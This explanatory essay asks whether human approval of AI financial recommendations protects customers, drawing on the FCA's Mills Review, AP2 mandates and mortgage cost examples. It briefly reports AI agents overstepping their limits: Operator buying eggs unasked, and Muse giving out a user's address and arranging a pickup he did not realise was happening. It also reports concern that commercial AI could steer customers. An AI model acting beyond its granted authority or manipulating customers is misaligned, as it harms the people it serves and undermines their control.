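# Whether human final approval is a real safeguard when AI recommends financial products

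## What the approval step is and when it counts as a safeguard

Human final approval means that when an AI system recommends a financial product or prepares a transaction, nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. This acceptance is the approval step. The product might be a mortgage, a savings account, an insurance policy or a portfolio of funds. The person might be the customer, tapping a button on a phone, or a broker or underwriter signing off the case.

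AI is already common on both sides of these transactions. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level. More than half of the industry respondents were piloting or deploying AI agents, which can take steps such as filling in an application as well as answer questions. Most of those agents still did narrow tasks under human oversight.

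An approval step can exist without stopping unsuitable recommendations. A recommendation is unsuitable when the product does not fit the customer's needs, means or tolerance for loss, judged on what anyone could have known at the time. A fund may have been suitable even if it falls in value the next year. A five-year fixed mortgage with a large exit charge is unsuitable for someone who plans to sell the house next spring, however good the rate.

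### The customer and the professional reviewer

When the customer gives the final approval, their own money is at stake. They also know things that aren't on file, such as that their job feels shaky, a parent may need to move in, or the £8,000 they lent a brother is not coming back. But they see only what the screen shows, which may be little more than a price, a fee and a total. The screen may leave out the option the AI ranked second and the lenders the AI never searched. The customer can only accept, cancel or ask for another proposal.

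A professional reviewer is an adviser, broker, banker or underwriter who signs off a recommendation for someone else. They usually have a case file with payslips, a credit report, the lender's criteria, the AI's output and perhaps some reasons for it. They can also do more about a problem, such as ask for a missing document, shorten the loan, swap the product or refuse the case. But they know only what somebody has written down about the customer's life.

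Mills leaves firms to decide where they need human approval, what a professional reviewer should see and how to record a challenge. He warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. He expects firms to sort tasks by risk, automating more where an action is routine and easy to reverse, and applying stronger controls where it is valuable or matters a lot to the customer. A firm can have a person approve each action beforehand, supervise while the work runs, or review only exceptions. With supervision or review by exception, the person may look too late to stop the AI from sending an application.

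Many recommendations are approved twice, such as when a broker signs off a mortgage and the customer then accepts it. Two approvals can protect the customer better than one, unless each person assumes the other did the checking.

### The five roles in the Mills Review

Mills lists five roles for the human, ordered by how much the AI does by itself. He credits the scale to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a July 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues.

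1. The operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a product's terms.
2. The collaborator plans and acts together with the AI, as when someone compares savings products and refines the comparison along the way.
3. The consultant is the person whom the AI consults. The AI takes the lead, builds a plan for switching accounts, say, and asks for preferences. The human still decides.
4. The approver receives an application or transfer that the AI has prepared, and authorises it.
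5. The observer lets the AI act continuously within limits agreed beforehand, and monitors the results.

The approval step belongs most clearly to the approver, but its boundaries are unclear. Someone in the consultant's role who takes the AI's recommendation and opens the account has also approved it, with more effort. In Mills's description, an approver authorises "key steps", so somebody has already decided which steps are key. Mills notes that at this stage much depends on how well people set the permissions and safeguards in advance.

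He does not predict that every service will move all the way along the scale, but one in five UK adults in the review's research were already open to AI making decisions for them.

### What current products do without asking

The finance tools inside ChatGPT and Claude cannot act for customers, so they give customers no action to approve. OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT* rules out moving money, paying bills, trading, opening or closing accounts, changing retirement contributions and filing taxes. ChatGPT's tool can still influence a customer's decisions considerably. It can review how a portfolio is split, help plan debt repayment and explain the trade-offs of moving idle cash into an account that pays more. A customer who wants to follow the advice has to carry it out elsewhere.

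Anthropic's version for Claude, which began rolling out to paying US subscribers on 5 November 2026, has access to less data. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* that the connection is read-only and runs through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Claude receives balances, credit limits and up to 24 months of transactions, but not investment holdings, interest rates or loan terms. It therefore cannot judge from the linked accounts whether someone is paying too much for a mortgage. Anthropic says the tool is not designed to give investment advice.

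The read-only link is a firmer barrier than a promise to ask before acting. An assistant with a customer's banking password could in principle do whatever the customer can do. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that Bank of America has cautioned its customers against sharing their passwords.

Depending on the question, a user of either tool is an operator, a collaborator or a consultant. OpenAI wants to go further. The user would be an approver in the example from its May 2026 announcement, where a customer gets a credit card recommendation, checks the odds of acceptance and submits the application, all inside ChatGPT.

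Trading through ChatGPT already works that way, using a separate plugin from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to CoinLab's *Coinbase adds ChatGPT trading with customer approval for each order* (2026), a customer asks in ordinary language to buy a coin or a share, the interface displays the estimated price, fees and total cost, and no order goes out unless the customer confirms it. This approval step is about as clear as it could be, but the figures only show what the trade will cost. They don't help customers work out whether they should buy the asset at all, given their savings and debts. Coinbase warns that AI agents can make mistakes and makes the customer responsible for the transactions. Revoking the plugin's access stops new actions but doesn't cancel orders already placed.

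ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, shows where approval design is heading, although it is for shopping rather than financial products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, users review the items, the total and the card, then approve with something like Face ID or a fingerprint, and each approval creates a record of what they allowed. A fingerprint is good evidence of who approved a purchase, but it doesn't show that they read the screen. The per-purchase check may also be temporary, because OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to their agent entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, which would leave them observing purchases rather than approving them.

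With Meta's agent, Muse, the same person fills both roles. Once a user has shared a goal, Muse "advances the work on its own", according to Meta, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate. But it must ask the user for permission at every checkout, even if the user has already linked a shop account or stored a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

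The gap between those two rules can matter. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. According to screenshots he posted, the agent haggled with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without him realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authority he had already given. This is one anecdote from the product's first weeks, but a rule about purchases would not have helped him, because he was selling.

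It is less clear whether customers approve the actions of Starling Assistant, from the UK bank Starling. A customer can say that they need £500 for a trip to Paris in July, and the assistant will calculate a monthly savings schedule and set up automatic transfers into a Space, a separate pot within the account. It can also organise bill payments. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) describes an assistant that executes such tasks directly from a prompt, and mentions no confirmation before each one. The customer is an approver if the assistant asks for confirmation; otherwise their only decision is the prompt, which they give before the AI has worked out the numbers. A missing confirmation hardly matters for savings, because the customer can move the money back from the Space, but a payment to someone else is harder to undo.

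Robinhood, the US broker, appears to have gone furthest. In September 2026 it rolled out trading agents to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Users can create their own agents in the app, and IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes these agents as trading independently. If so, the customer is an observer, and the decision that counts is the one they make when they set up the agent. If the app asked them to confirm every order, they would be in the same position as the Coinbase customer.

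Some firms would rather keep outside agents away altogether. Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them, Constantin reports.

### A test for whether approval helps

Two products can have the same button and protect their customers very differently, because so much depends on what people do when the button appears. The natural comparison is with the same AI and no approval step. Per case, the gain from adding a human is:

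Net benefit = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·l − c

Here p is the share of recommendations that are unsuitable, d (the detection rate) is the share of those that the human rejects or corrects, and L is the loss avoided each time. The first term is therefore the value of the catches. The second term is the damage the human does, where f (the false rejection rate) is the share of suitable recommendations that the human rejects or makes worse, and l is the loss from each of those mistakes. The last term, c, is the burden of reviewing a case, which is wages for a broker and mostly time and bother for a customer. Approval is working as a safeguard if the total is above zero, but customers and firms together would be better off without it if the total is below zero.

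The formula counts only the combined total for the firm and the customer, not how it is split between them. The firm may pay c while the customer bears L, and the law on who bears a loss after a human has approved can shift the sums between them. The formula also holds only if a rejection leads to a better outcome, which it doesn't when a customer turns down a bad mortgage and then signs a worse one.

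Much of the research on human review concerns habits that lower d or raise f. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely because it is usually right. For example, a broker who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row skims the next one. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. For example, a broker has the payslip open and can see that the income does not match, but uses the AI's figure anyway. The bad mortgage goes through in both cases, but the remedies may differ, because better information on the screen does little for a complacent broker who is not reading it.

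Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It raises f. An averse reviewer will reject some bad recommendations along with the good ones, so a high number of rejections can look like vigilance.

Anchoring means making a final choice that stays close to the first figure or option seen. Suppose the AI proposes that a customer who can afford to borrow only £240,000 borrow £300,000, and the customer reduces it to £290,000. That change might be recorded as a correction, but it avoids only part of the loss. Anchoring can therefore reduce L while d still looks high.

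Choice architecture is the way a screen or form presents the options: their order, their wording, the effort each one takes, and the default, which is the option that takes effect if the person changes nothing. The company that builds the screen controls this presentation.

### How often the recommendations are unsuitable

Everything in the formula depends on p, and a value for p is hard to find. OpenAI has published scores that might seem to help. It worked with more than 50 finance professionals to grade ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for conversations with connected accounts when the tool launched in May 2026, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5.

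The score is a weighted blend of accuracy and expert-graded quality, with no cutoff between suitable and unsuitable recommendations, so it doesn't show that about a fifth of them are unsuitable. An answer can lose marks for leaving out a caveat but still point the customer to the right account, or be clear, careful and well organised but recommend the wrong loan. OpenAI also chose hard tasks, which makes the score a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, and it graded its own product. The announcement compares the new models with earlier ones but gives no score for human advisers on the same tasks.

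A usable estimate of p would require giving the AI a batch of realistic cases, having it name a specific product for each, and asking qualified advisers who do not know where the recommendations came from to count the unsuitable ones. The estimate would apply only to that task and data. The same model could do well on savings accounts and badly on mortgages, and it would probably do worse when it cannot see the customer's existing loan terms. OpenAI notes that some institutions share balances but not interest rates, due dates or full transaction histories. Until someone has run this test for a given product, the value of p in any calculation is an assumption.

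### Two reviewers compared

In an invented batch of 1,000 mortgage recommendations, 50 are unsuitable, so p is 5%. Stopping an unsuitable mortgage saves £5,000. Rejecting a suitable one costs £200, perhaps through delay and a slightly worse rate. Each review costs £10.

Reviewer A rejects 10% of everything, good and bad alike. Reviewer B rejects 60% of the bad recommendations and 5% of the good ones.

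| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable cases rejected, out of 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Suitable cases rejected, out of 950 | 95 | 47.5 (on average) |
| Loss avoided | £25,000 | £150,000 |
| Cost of false rejections | £19,000 | £9,500 |
| Cost of review | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Net result | −£4,000 | +£130,500 |
| Share of cases approved | 90% | about 92% |

Reviewer A chooses which cases to reject no better than chance, and the review loses £4,000. Reviewer B's review gains £130,500, even though B approves more cases than A. A manager or regulator who saw only the approval rates would probably think A was stricter. An approval rate alone cannot show whether review works, because it counts helpful and harmful rejections alike. To tell A from B, somebody has to know which recommendations were bad, for instance by planting known bad cases among the real ones.

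The assumptions are also questionable, especially the £200 cost of a false rejection. It is so low that a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 recommendations would come out £50,000 ahead, which is an absurd way to run a mortgage business. If a false rejection costs £1,000 instead, for example because the buyer loses the house, rejecting everything loses £710,000. Reviewer A then loses £80,000, while Reviewer B, who can tell good recommendations from bad, still gains £92,500.

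Even a good reviewer saves money overall only if the AI makes enough errors to catch. Suppose the £200 figure still applies, but the AI improves until only 5 recommendations in 1,000 are unsuitable. With the same detection rate, Reviewer B catches three of them and saves £15,000, but the false rejections and reviews cost £19,950. B breaks even at just under 7 unsuitable recommendations in 1,000. Below that, the approval step costs more than it saves, unless the remaining errors cost much more than £5,000 each.

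## The case that human approval protects customers

People who defend human approval argue from what a person can do that an AI can't, and seldom say how many bad recommendations approval stops. Shannon Reid is president of Osaic, a US wealth management firm with more than 10,000 advisers. She thinks the need for a human in the loop becomes "100 times more important" as AI tools move into personal finance (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs Taktile, which sells decision software to financial firms, also wants human review where a case calls for judgement (Adam Mills, 2026, *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*). Anthropic says in *Agents for financial services* that users review and approve Claude's work before it goes to a client or anyone acts on it.

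Most of these people have a commercial interest in making this case. Osaic earns its money from human advice, and an AI company that tells its users to check everything can point to that warning when the output is wrong. Their arguments may still be good, but each needs checking separately because it depends on different conditions.

### Facts the AI was never given

Andrew Altfest, who runs a US wealth management firm, gives the example of an 80-year-old widow who may prefer a simple portfolio to one that earns the highest return. AI "can't capture that", he says in InvestmentNews' *As Anthropic deepens its push into finance* (2026). That claim seems too strong, since an AI could ask her whether she would accept a slightly lower return in exchange for fewer accounts.

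The argument is stronger for facts that nobody thinks to mention. Paul Brett, a mortgage consultant, writes in Mortgage Soup's *The human adviser in an AI mortgage market* that good advisers notice inconsistencies and test assumptions that clients have mistaken for facts. A first-time buyer may ask for speed when they need someone to explain the risk of buying a house that leaves them with no savings. Customers also hold facts back on purpose. Reid refuses to give ChatGPT her bank details, and in the survey for Sheldon Mills's review only 13% of UK adults were willing to give AI tools real-time access to their financial information. Even a very good model will often have incomplete information about the customer.

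This argument mainly supports approval by the customer, who already has the missing facts. A professional reviewer has to ask for them, and some clients don't want that conversation. Mortgage Solutions' *When lender nudges arrive before advice* (2026) describes clients who pick a deal after a prompt from their lender, then ring their adviser and ask, "Can you just check this looks right?" An adviser who answers only that question may never hear about the new job or the baby.

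### A mortgage with an early repayment charge

Suppose an AI compares mortgages for someone borrowing £250,000. It picks a five-year fix because the rate is 0.2 percentage points lower than on a mortgage the borrower could leave without a fee after two years. But the borrower expects to move in two years, and would then have to pay a 3% early repayment charge to leave the five-year fix.

- The charge is 3% of £250,000, or £7,500.
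- The interest saved over two years is 0.2% × £250,000 × 2, or about £1,000.
- A veto is therefore worth about £6,500.

The AI's calculations were correct, but it ranked the mortgages by rate and had no information about the move. Brokers know this trade-off well. City AM's *Three reasons AI will not replace the mortgage broker* lists "rate versus flexibility" among the choices that still require a skilled adviser.

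To avoid the loss at the approval step, the borrower must see the charge, connect it with the move and have another mortgage available. Suppose 80% of borrowers in this position see the charge, half of those think of the move, and half of those have an alternative ready. Then only 20% avoid the loss, and the approval step is worth £1,300 to the average borrower, not £6,500. A broker would probably do better at spotting the charge and finding another lender, but can't connect the charge with a move that nobody has mentioned. Either a broker or an AI could find out about the move by asking, "Do you expect to move before the deal ends?"

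The example treats the debt as constant, but on a 25-year repayment mortgage at 5% the borrower would owe about £239,000 after two years, which reduces the value of the veto to about £6,200. It also ignores arrangement fees and assumes the borrower will move. If the borrower stays for all five years and the alternative remains 0.2 percentage points more expensive throughout, the veto costs them £2,500. On those figures, rejecting the five-year fix saves money on average only if the chance of moving is above about 28%.

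The example's biggest simplification is that it leaves out porting, which means taking the mortgage to the new home and so avoiding the charge. Porting has conditions that customers don't always know about. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5924722*, a UK dispute, a couple paid a charge of over £18,000 and complained that the advice firm had not properly explained a minimum equity requirement that could affect porting. The ombudsman provisionally proposed to uphold the complaint in part. The borrower in *DRN 5385850* had a rate fixed until April 2027, wanted to port the loan in 2023, and says the adviser promised there would be no penalties.

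Both complaints concern human advisers, so having a professional involved doesn't reliably prevent this kind of loss. But the complaints can't show how often advisers do prevent it, because customers whose adviser spotted the charge have nothing to complain about.

### Gross errors and actions nobody asked for

Some mistakes take much less skill to catch. In an older op-ed, Sarah Hammer of the Wharton School worried that an AI might recommend far too much risk for a retiree's portfolio. If a retired teacher asks for steady income and the AI proposes putting 95% of her pension into technology shares, an adviser should see the problem at a glance. Altfest compares the AI to an assistant whose work he would want to review first.

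Errors like this are a reason to favour professional review, because the adviser knows what a normal portfolio for a 70-year-old looks like. The teacher may not, and that may be why she went to the AI.

The customer is the better check on actions that nobody requested, because they know what they asked for. AARP, the US organisation for older people, recounts that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, once spent $31 on a dozen eggs without being asked to. An approval screen showing the eggs and the price would probably have prevented the purchase. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the later agent would request permission before "actions of consequence", and according to AARP the company also trained it to refuse bank transfers.

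This protection depends on the AI stopping to ask, which training can't guarantee. The security check in ChatGPT Wallet is harder to skip because the agent gets a payment token instead of the card details (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

The error also has to be visible. A transfer of £5,000 instead of £500 stands out on a confirmation screen, but a pension forecast that assumes the customer will work until 75 may look normal.

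### Consent

Customers would have a reason to want final approval even if it caught no errors, because the money is theirs. One participant in the focus groups for Sheldon Mills's review said, "At the end of the day, it's my decision." In the review's survey of 5,026 UK adults, 30% said they would use an AI that asks permission before each action, and one in five said they would let it act by itself.

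More people, 36%, would use an AI that only makes recommendations. So asking for permission makes AI agents acceptable to some people, while others would rather the AI took no action. Most respondents have never tried these products, and they may feel differently after a year of being asked to approve every bill.

The need for consent is a reason to require the customer's own approval. A broker's signature can't replace that consent unless the customer has authorized the broker to give it. The formula for net benefit doesn't include the value of consent, but a customer can reasonably accept extra inconvenience, or even a slightly worse return, to make the decision themselves.

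But the customer has to know roughly what they are agreeing to. A borrower who approves the five-year fix without noticing the charge has agreed to a mortgage, but it would be odd to say they agreed to pay £7,500 if they moved house. Consent does not obviously require a fresh approval for every action, since people can agree in advance. Mills doubts that agreeing once is enough for an AI that keeps acting, partly because the harm may happen before the customer knows about it.

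### Someone who must answer for the decision

Brian Green, chief product officer at Merit Financial Advisors, says "the line is accountability". He told InvestmentNews that "a human must own the decision" when a recommendation affects someone's retirement or family. Mortgage Soup's *AI for brokers* gives UK brokers the same rule: "A named, accountable human signs off advice in your firm", even if a model wrote the first draft. The lender Accord Mortgages goes further in *The Growth Series*, telling brokers that keeping control of the final output is what makes AI safe to use. That claim is too strong, because a broker can have full control of a document and still miss its errors.

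A named reviewer could protect the customer in two ways. First, someone who may have to explain a decision later has a reason to take more care over it, which would raise the detection rate. Second, even a reviewer who caught nothing would give the customer a person to question if things went wrong, regardless of who is legally required to pay.

Both arguments support review by a professional. When customers approve their own mortgages, the record of approval names the person who loses money if the loan goes wrong. It may help the firm in a dispute, but it gives the customer nobody to turn to.

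It is less clear that accountability requires someone to approve each case. The UK's Senior Managers Regime already makes named executives personally accountable for their part of a firm, whether or not anyone checked a particular mortgage. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, suggest that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

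Defenders of case-by-case approval can reply that people feel less responsible for decisions made at a distance. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, argue that firms rely on staff who feel enough ownership to speak up when something doesn't "feel right". They think this ownership weakens when people are remote from the AI's decisions, can't see how it works, or share responsibility with several other departments. An executive who oversees 40,000 automated mortgages a year is remote from each decision, but a broker who signs off a recommendation without seeing how the AI reached it may not feel much ownership either.

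### A pause before something hard to reverse

Green would keep some reviews manual even if they rarely changed the result. He says that going through a trade request and seeing the size of the numbers reminds an adviser that "this is someone's life savings". He thinks this matters most for advisers who are still learning. Brett says clients sometimes need an adviser to slow down a decision they are rushing.

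A pause before a decision helps both customers and professional reviewers, especially when the decision is hard to undo. Someone who completes on a five-year mortgage, for instance, faces a charge for leaving it early. Human approval provides that pause before the customer commits, whereas a cooling-off period lets them back out afterwards.

The pause helps only if people use it. A borrower who approves a mortgage with a fingerprint in a supermarket queue has about two seconds to remember the move, far less time than one who reads the summary in the evening and again the next morning. Waiting can also be expensive, for instance if the lender withdraws the rate.

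Frequent approvals could encourage bad decisions. InvestmentNews' *Is Wall Street's AI risk analysis right for RIA portfolios?* quotes a warning that a tool offering daily recommendations "invites exactly the behavior" that good advisers talk clients out of. An investor who must approve or reject a trade each morning has a reason to tinker with a portfolio they should probably leave alone.

### When a low detection rate is enough

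Human approval can be worthwhile even if reviewers miss most errors. Suppose 5% of an AI's mortgage recommendations are unsuitable, each catch is worth £6,500, and the reviewer catches only one bad recommendation in ten. The catches are worth 0.05 × 0.10 × £6,500, or £32.50 for every mortgage reviewed. If a review costs £10, the remaining benefit is £22.50. If each false rejection costs £1,000, the reviewer can reject up to about 2.4% of the suitable mortgages before that benefit is gone. A reviewer who rejects only the most obviously unsuitable recommendations could catch one in ten and stay within that limit.

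Larger losses strengthen the case for human approval, but very large losses may also be rare. Suppose a bad pension transfer costs the customer £100,000 and one recommendation in 1,000 is that bad. A reviewer who catches a tenth of these saves £10 per case on average, which only just covers a £10 review and leaves nothing to offset the cost of rejecting good recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 is that bad, the same reviewer saves £100 per case.

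These calculations also assume that adding a reviewer doesn't make anyone else less careful. But a firm might test its AI less thoroughly because a broker will look at the output anyway. In the mortgage example, the share of unsuitable recommendations would only have to rise from 5% to about 5.4% to cancel out what the reviewer saves, even if the reviewer never rejected a suitable one.

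## The case that approval is mostly a formality, and the case for limits set in advance

The worry that a firm will test its AI less because a broker checks the output is part of a wider complaint that human approval reassures people without protecting them. Critics often confuse this with a different complaint, that an AI agent is of little use if someone has to approve everything it does. The two complaints call for different remedies. If approval fails because a tired broker skims the file, a lighter workload might help. But someone who objects to the interruptions would want fewer of them even if every customer read everything carefully before approving it.

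### False assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 such policies. He found that people can't do the checking the policies expect, and that officials get a "false sense of security" about using flawed tools because a human is supposed to catch the mistakes. He also thinks blame for those mistakes shifts to the person operating the tool.

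One of his cases is State v. Loomis, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, partly because a judge would still make the decision. If judges can't tell a good score from a bad one, their involvement does little to protect the defendant, even though it helped persuade the court to allow the score.

Green writes about governments, though he thinks much of his analysis applies elsewhere. Unlike a defendant whose court uses the score, a borrower can try another broker, but reviewers' working conditions may be similar. In 2025 he still said that overseers are on a tight schedule with "many cases to review", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Experiments can test his claim that people review badly, as the European Commission has done with biased recommendations.

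Even if he is right about that, weak review may still be better than none. A broker who catches one in ten bad mortgages can be worth paying for, as long as nobody expects more of them. The false assurance does harm when it changes what someone does, for example when a firm skips a test, a customer doesn't read the offer, or a regulator allows a product it would otherwise have refused.

If a regulator allows a mortgage AI only because brokers sign off on its work, then without the approval step there would be no AI. The approval step therefore deserves some of the credit or blame for everything the AI does. It could well deserve credit if the AI recommends better mortgages than brokers did by themselves.

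Green wants agencies to show evidence that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, but he doesn't want to simply remove the human. He calls it an "open empirical question" whether better forms of oversight would work. A lender could meet a similar standard by testing, before launch, whether its brokers catch planted errors. Until it does, it has little basis for listing them as a safeguard.

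### Weaker checks before the human

A mortgage recommendation can go through several checks before a broker sees it. The firm may test the model before launch, compare the stated income with payslips, and run fixed rules that block, for example, a loan that continues long past retirement. These checks cost money and slow down sales. A manager who relies on the broker to catch mistakes might switch off a rule that holds up too many cases, or launch a model with an error rate they would not accept if its recommendations went straight to customers. The approval step would then raise p, the share of unsuitable recommendations that reach the human.

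The better the reviewer, the further p can rise before the approval step does more harm than good. Reviewer B, from the invented batch of 1,000 mortgages, caught 60% of the bad recommendations. With that reviewer, p would have to rise from 5% to about 11.6% before the firm and its customers would be better off with the original checks and no reviewer. With the reviewer who catches only one in ten, the limit is about 5.4%. So a firm can let its other checks slacken somewhat if its reviewers are good but hardly at all if they are poor, and it may not know which they are.

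Green argues from cases in Wisconsin, Detroit and Austria that human oversight leads people to scrutinise flawed tools less. He doesn't measure the effect, and neither does Mills. The cases show that people point to human review when they defend a tool, but not how much more testing would have happened without that review.

The relaxed-checks argument is plausible, but it gives no estimate of the size of the effect. A lender could measure this fairly easily by telling half of its development teams that brokers will review the model's output and the other half that the output will go straight to customers, then comparing the error rates of the models they hand over. The result might even favour approval, because brokers who send back bad recommendations give developers a list of errors to fix.

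### Customers who only approve

Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard". He thinks it will not be enough for firms to say that a person is "in the loop".

Mills has a different concern about customers. Those who only approve or observe have less contact with the process, so they may be less likely to notice poor treatment. Someone comparing savings accounts might see that the bank's own account always comes first and that the best rate is three pages further on, but someone who receives one completed application sees none of this. Mills worries that a commercial AI could push a sale, discourage switching or play down what an insurance policy excludes, and could adapt this steering to each person.

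He offers no data on how often this happens, but his survey suggests who might be vulnerable. About 26% of UK adults trust AI to avoid misleading them, to admit when it doesn't know something, or both. Most of this group also feel confident using AI. The survey measured attitudes, though, and some of them may read a mortgage offer very closely.

Handing over the search could also protect customers. If they don't visit a bank's website, they won't be pressured by its countdown timer. Mills suggests that an independent agent, set up by the customer rather than a financial firm, could filter out manipulative prompts and compare products consistently.

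### Why approving every action may not last

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues that requiring approval for each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet "will not last, and it shouldn't". She calls an agent that needs approval every time "a faster checkout button, not an agent".

Her point applies well to some financial tasks. Suppose an agent finds a savings account that pays 0.2 percentage points more on £10,000, a gain of about £1.67 a month. Plenty of people would ignore the request to approve the move. Mills estimates that £300 billion is in low-interest accounts in the UK, and an agent that has to wait for busy customers will probably leave much of it there.

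People choose a mortgage only once every few years, and it is worth reading for ten minutes for a chance to avoid a £6,500 mistake. The objection to interruptions is therefore strong for small, frequent actions that are easy to reverse, but weak for large commitments.

Wagman imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The agent was authorized to make every payment, and every merchant delivered what it sold, but the trip is nothing like what the family wanted.

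Wagman uses this example to show what can go wrong once people approve an instruction instead of each purchase. But a parent who had to approve the flights would have had a decent chance of spotting the wrong dates, though they would have been less likely to notice the missing bags. Wagman seems to partly accept that approval can catch mistakes, because one of the instructions she would let users give is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which keeps approval for actions the user picks out in advance.

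In place of routine approval, she first proposes that an agent's permissions record the user's goals and priorities, the trade-offs they accept and the situations in which the agent must consult them. Merchants, payment companies and anyone settling a dispute could then check the agent's actions against the relevant parts of that record.

Her second proposal is to decide in advance who pays when an agent stays within its budget but gets the task wrong. She suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry similarly made companies that had not adopted chip technology bear certain counterfeit-fraud losses.

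Mills explains that when a firm can't tell who would pay for a mistake by another company's agent, it will probably add approval screens so that the customer confirms each step. Some of these screens would therefore exist mainly to settle who pays, and firms might keep them even if they caught no errors.

Wagman's third proposal is a duty of loyalty. OpenAI isn't taking a cut of Wallet transactions at launch, but a platform that later earns money from merchants would have a reason to favour them. Its agent could stay within every limit and still pick the lender that pays the platform the most, and the customer would be unlikely to notice from the approval screen. Financial regulators already address this conflict of interest among human brokers and advisers through disclosure rules and duties to act in the client's best interest.

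Mills wants something similar to her recorded permissions. He recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a framework in which customers give agents permissions that firms can verify, with a clear scope, limits and a way to revoke them. He would prefer to build this through Open Finance, the FCA's plan for sharing financial data, although he accepts that AI may move faster than that plan. The UK has no standard way to give an agent authority across different financial products.

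### How a signed mandate works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) shows what such permissions can look like. Google announced it in September 2025, and further work on it will take place within the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to AP2. The protocol covers purchases, starting with card payments.

Its central document is the mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy. A mandate carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If anyone changes the mandate after signing, the signature no longer matches.

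AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a customer who wants to buy a particular pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The purchase would go roughly as follows, based on the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*.

1. The customer describes the task, and the agent repeats back what it expects to buy.
2. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate sets the budget and the card. Both contain a key that ties them to this particular agent.
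3. A separate screen, which must run on fixed code without a language model, displays the mandates. The customer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
4. The customer leaves. When the price falls to $95, the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of what is in it.
5. The agent creates "closed" mandates for that exact basket and signs them with its own key.
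6. The company that supplies the card details compares the payment with the customer's limits, and the shop does the same with the basket. If everything fits, the payment goes through and the companies issue signed receipts. If something doesn't fit, they can refuse or bring the customer back to approve the final basket.

A customer who is present throughout can skip the open mandates. They see the finished basket and approve it directly, much as they would in ChatGPT Wallet.

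### What the signature can and cannot prove

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show which limits somebody signed, what the shop offered and whether the purchase stayed within them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes these records as evidence of what the user and the companies involved saw.

The limits also don't depend on the agent behaving well. The designers treat it as a potential attacker and require fixed code to check its payments, so an attempt to spend $140 on the shoes should fail.

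Like the fingerprint in ChatGPT Wallet, the signature can't show that the customer read the screen. It may not come from the customer's own key, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign after the customer approves. Anyone relying on that signature has to trust the provider's account of the approval.

Signed proof of intent catches only errors the agent makes after the customer signs, although AP2's documentation presents it as a direct answer to AI errors and hallucinations. If the customer signs for running shoes and the agent later puts boots in the basket, the shop will reject the purchase. But if the agent misunderstood the request at the start and wrote boots into the mandate, the boots will pass every later check, so the customer's only protection is to notice the word "boots" on the screen in step 3.

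The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants or how to settle a dispute. Wagman adds that a signature can't prove the agent acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

### A spending cap and an unsuitable mortgage

A spending limit is a weak test of whether a financial product is suitable. Suppose the borrower who expects to move in two years asks an agent for a £250,000 mortgage over 25 years that costs no more than £1,500 a month. A five-year fix at 5% would cost about £1,461 a month, and a mortgage at 5.2% that the borrower could leave without a fee after two years would cost about £1,491. Both are under the limit, but an agent looking for the lowest rate will pick the five-year fix, which has a £7,500 charge for leaving early.

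A stricter cap would make things worse. At £1,475 a month, it would rule out the better mortgage and leave only the unsuitable one.

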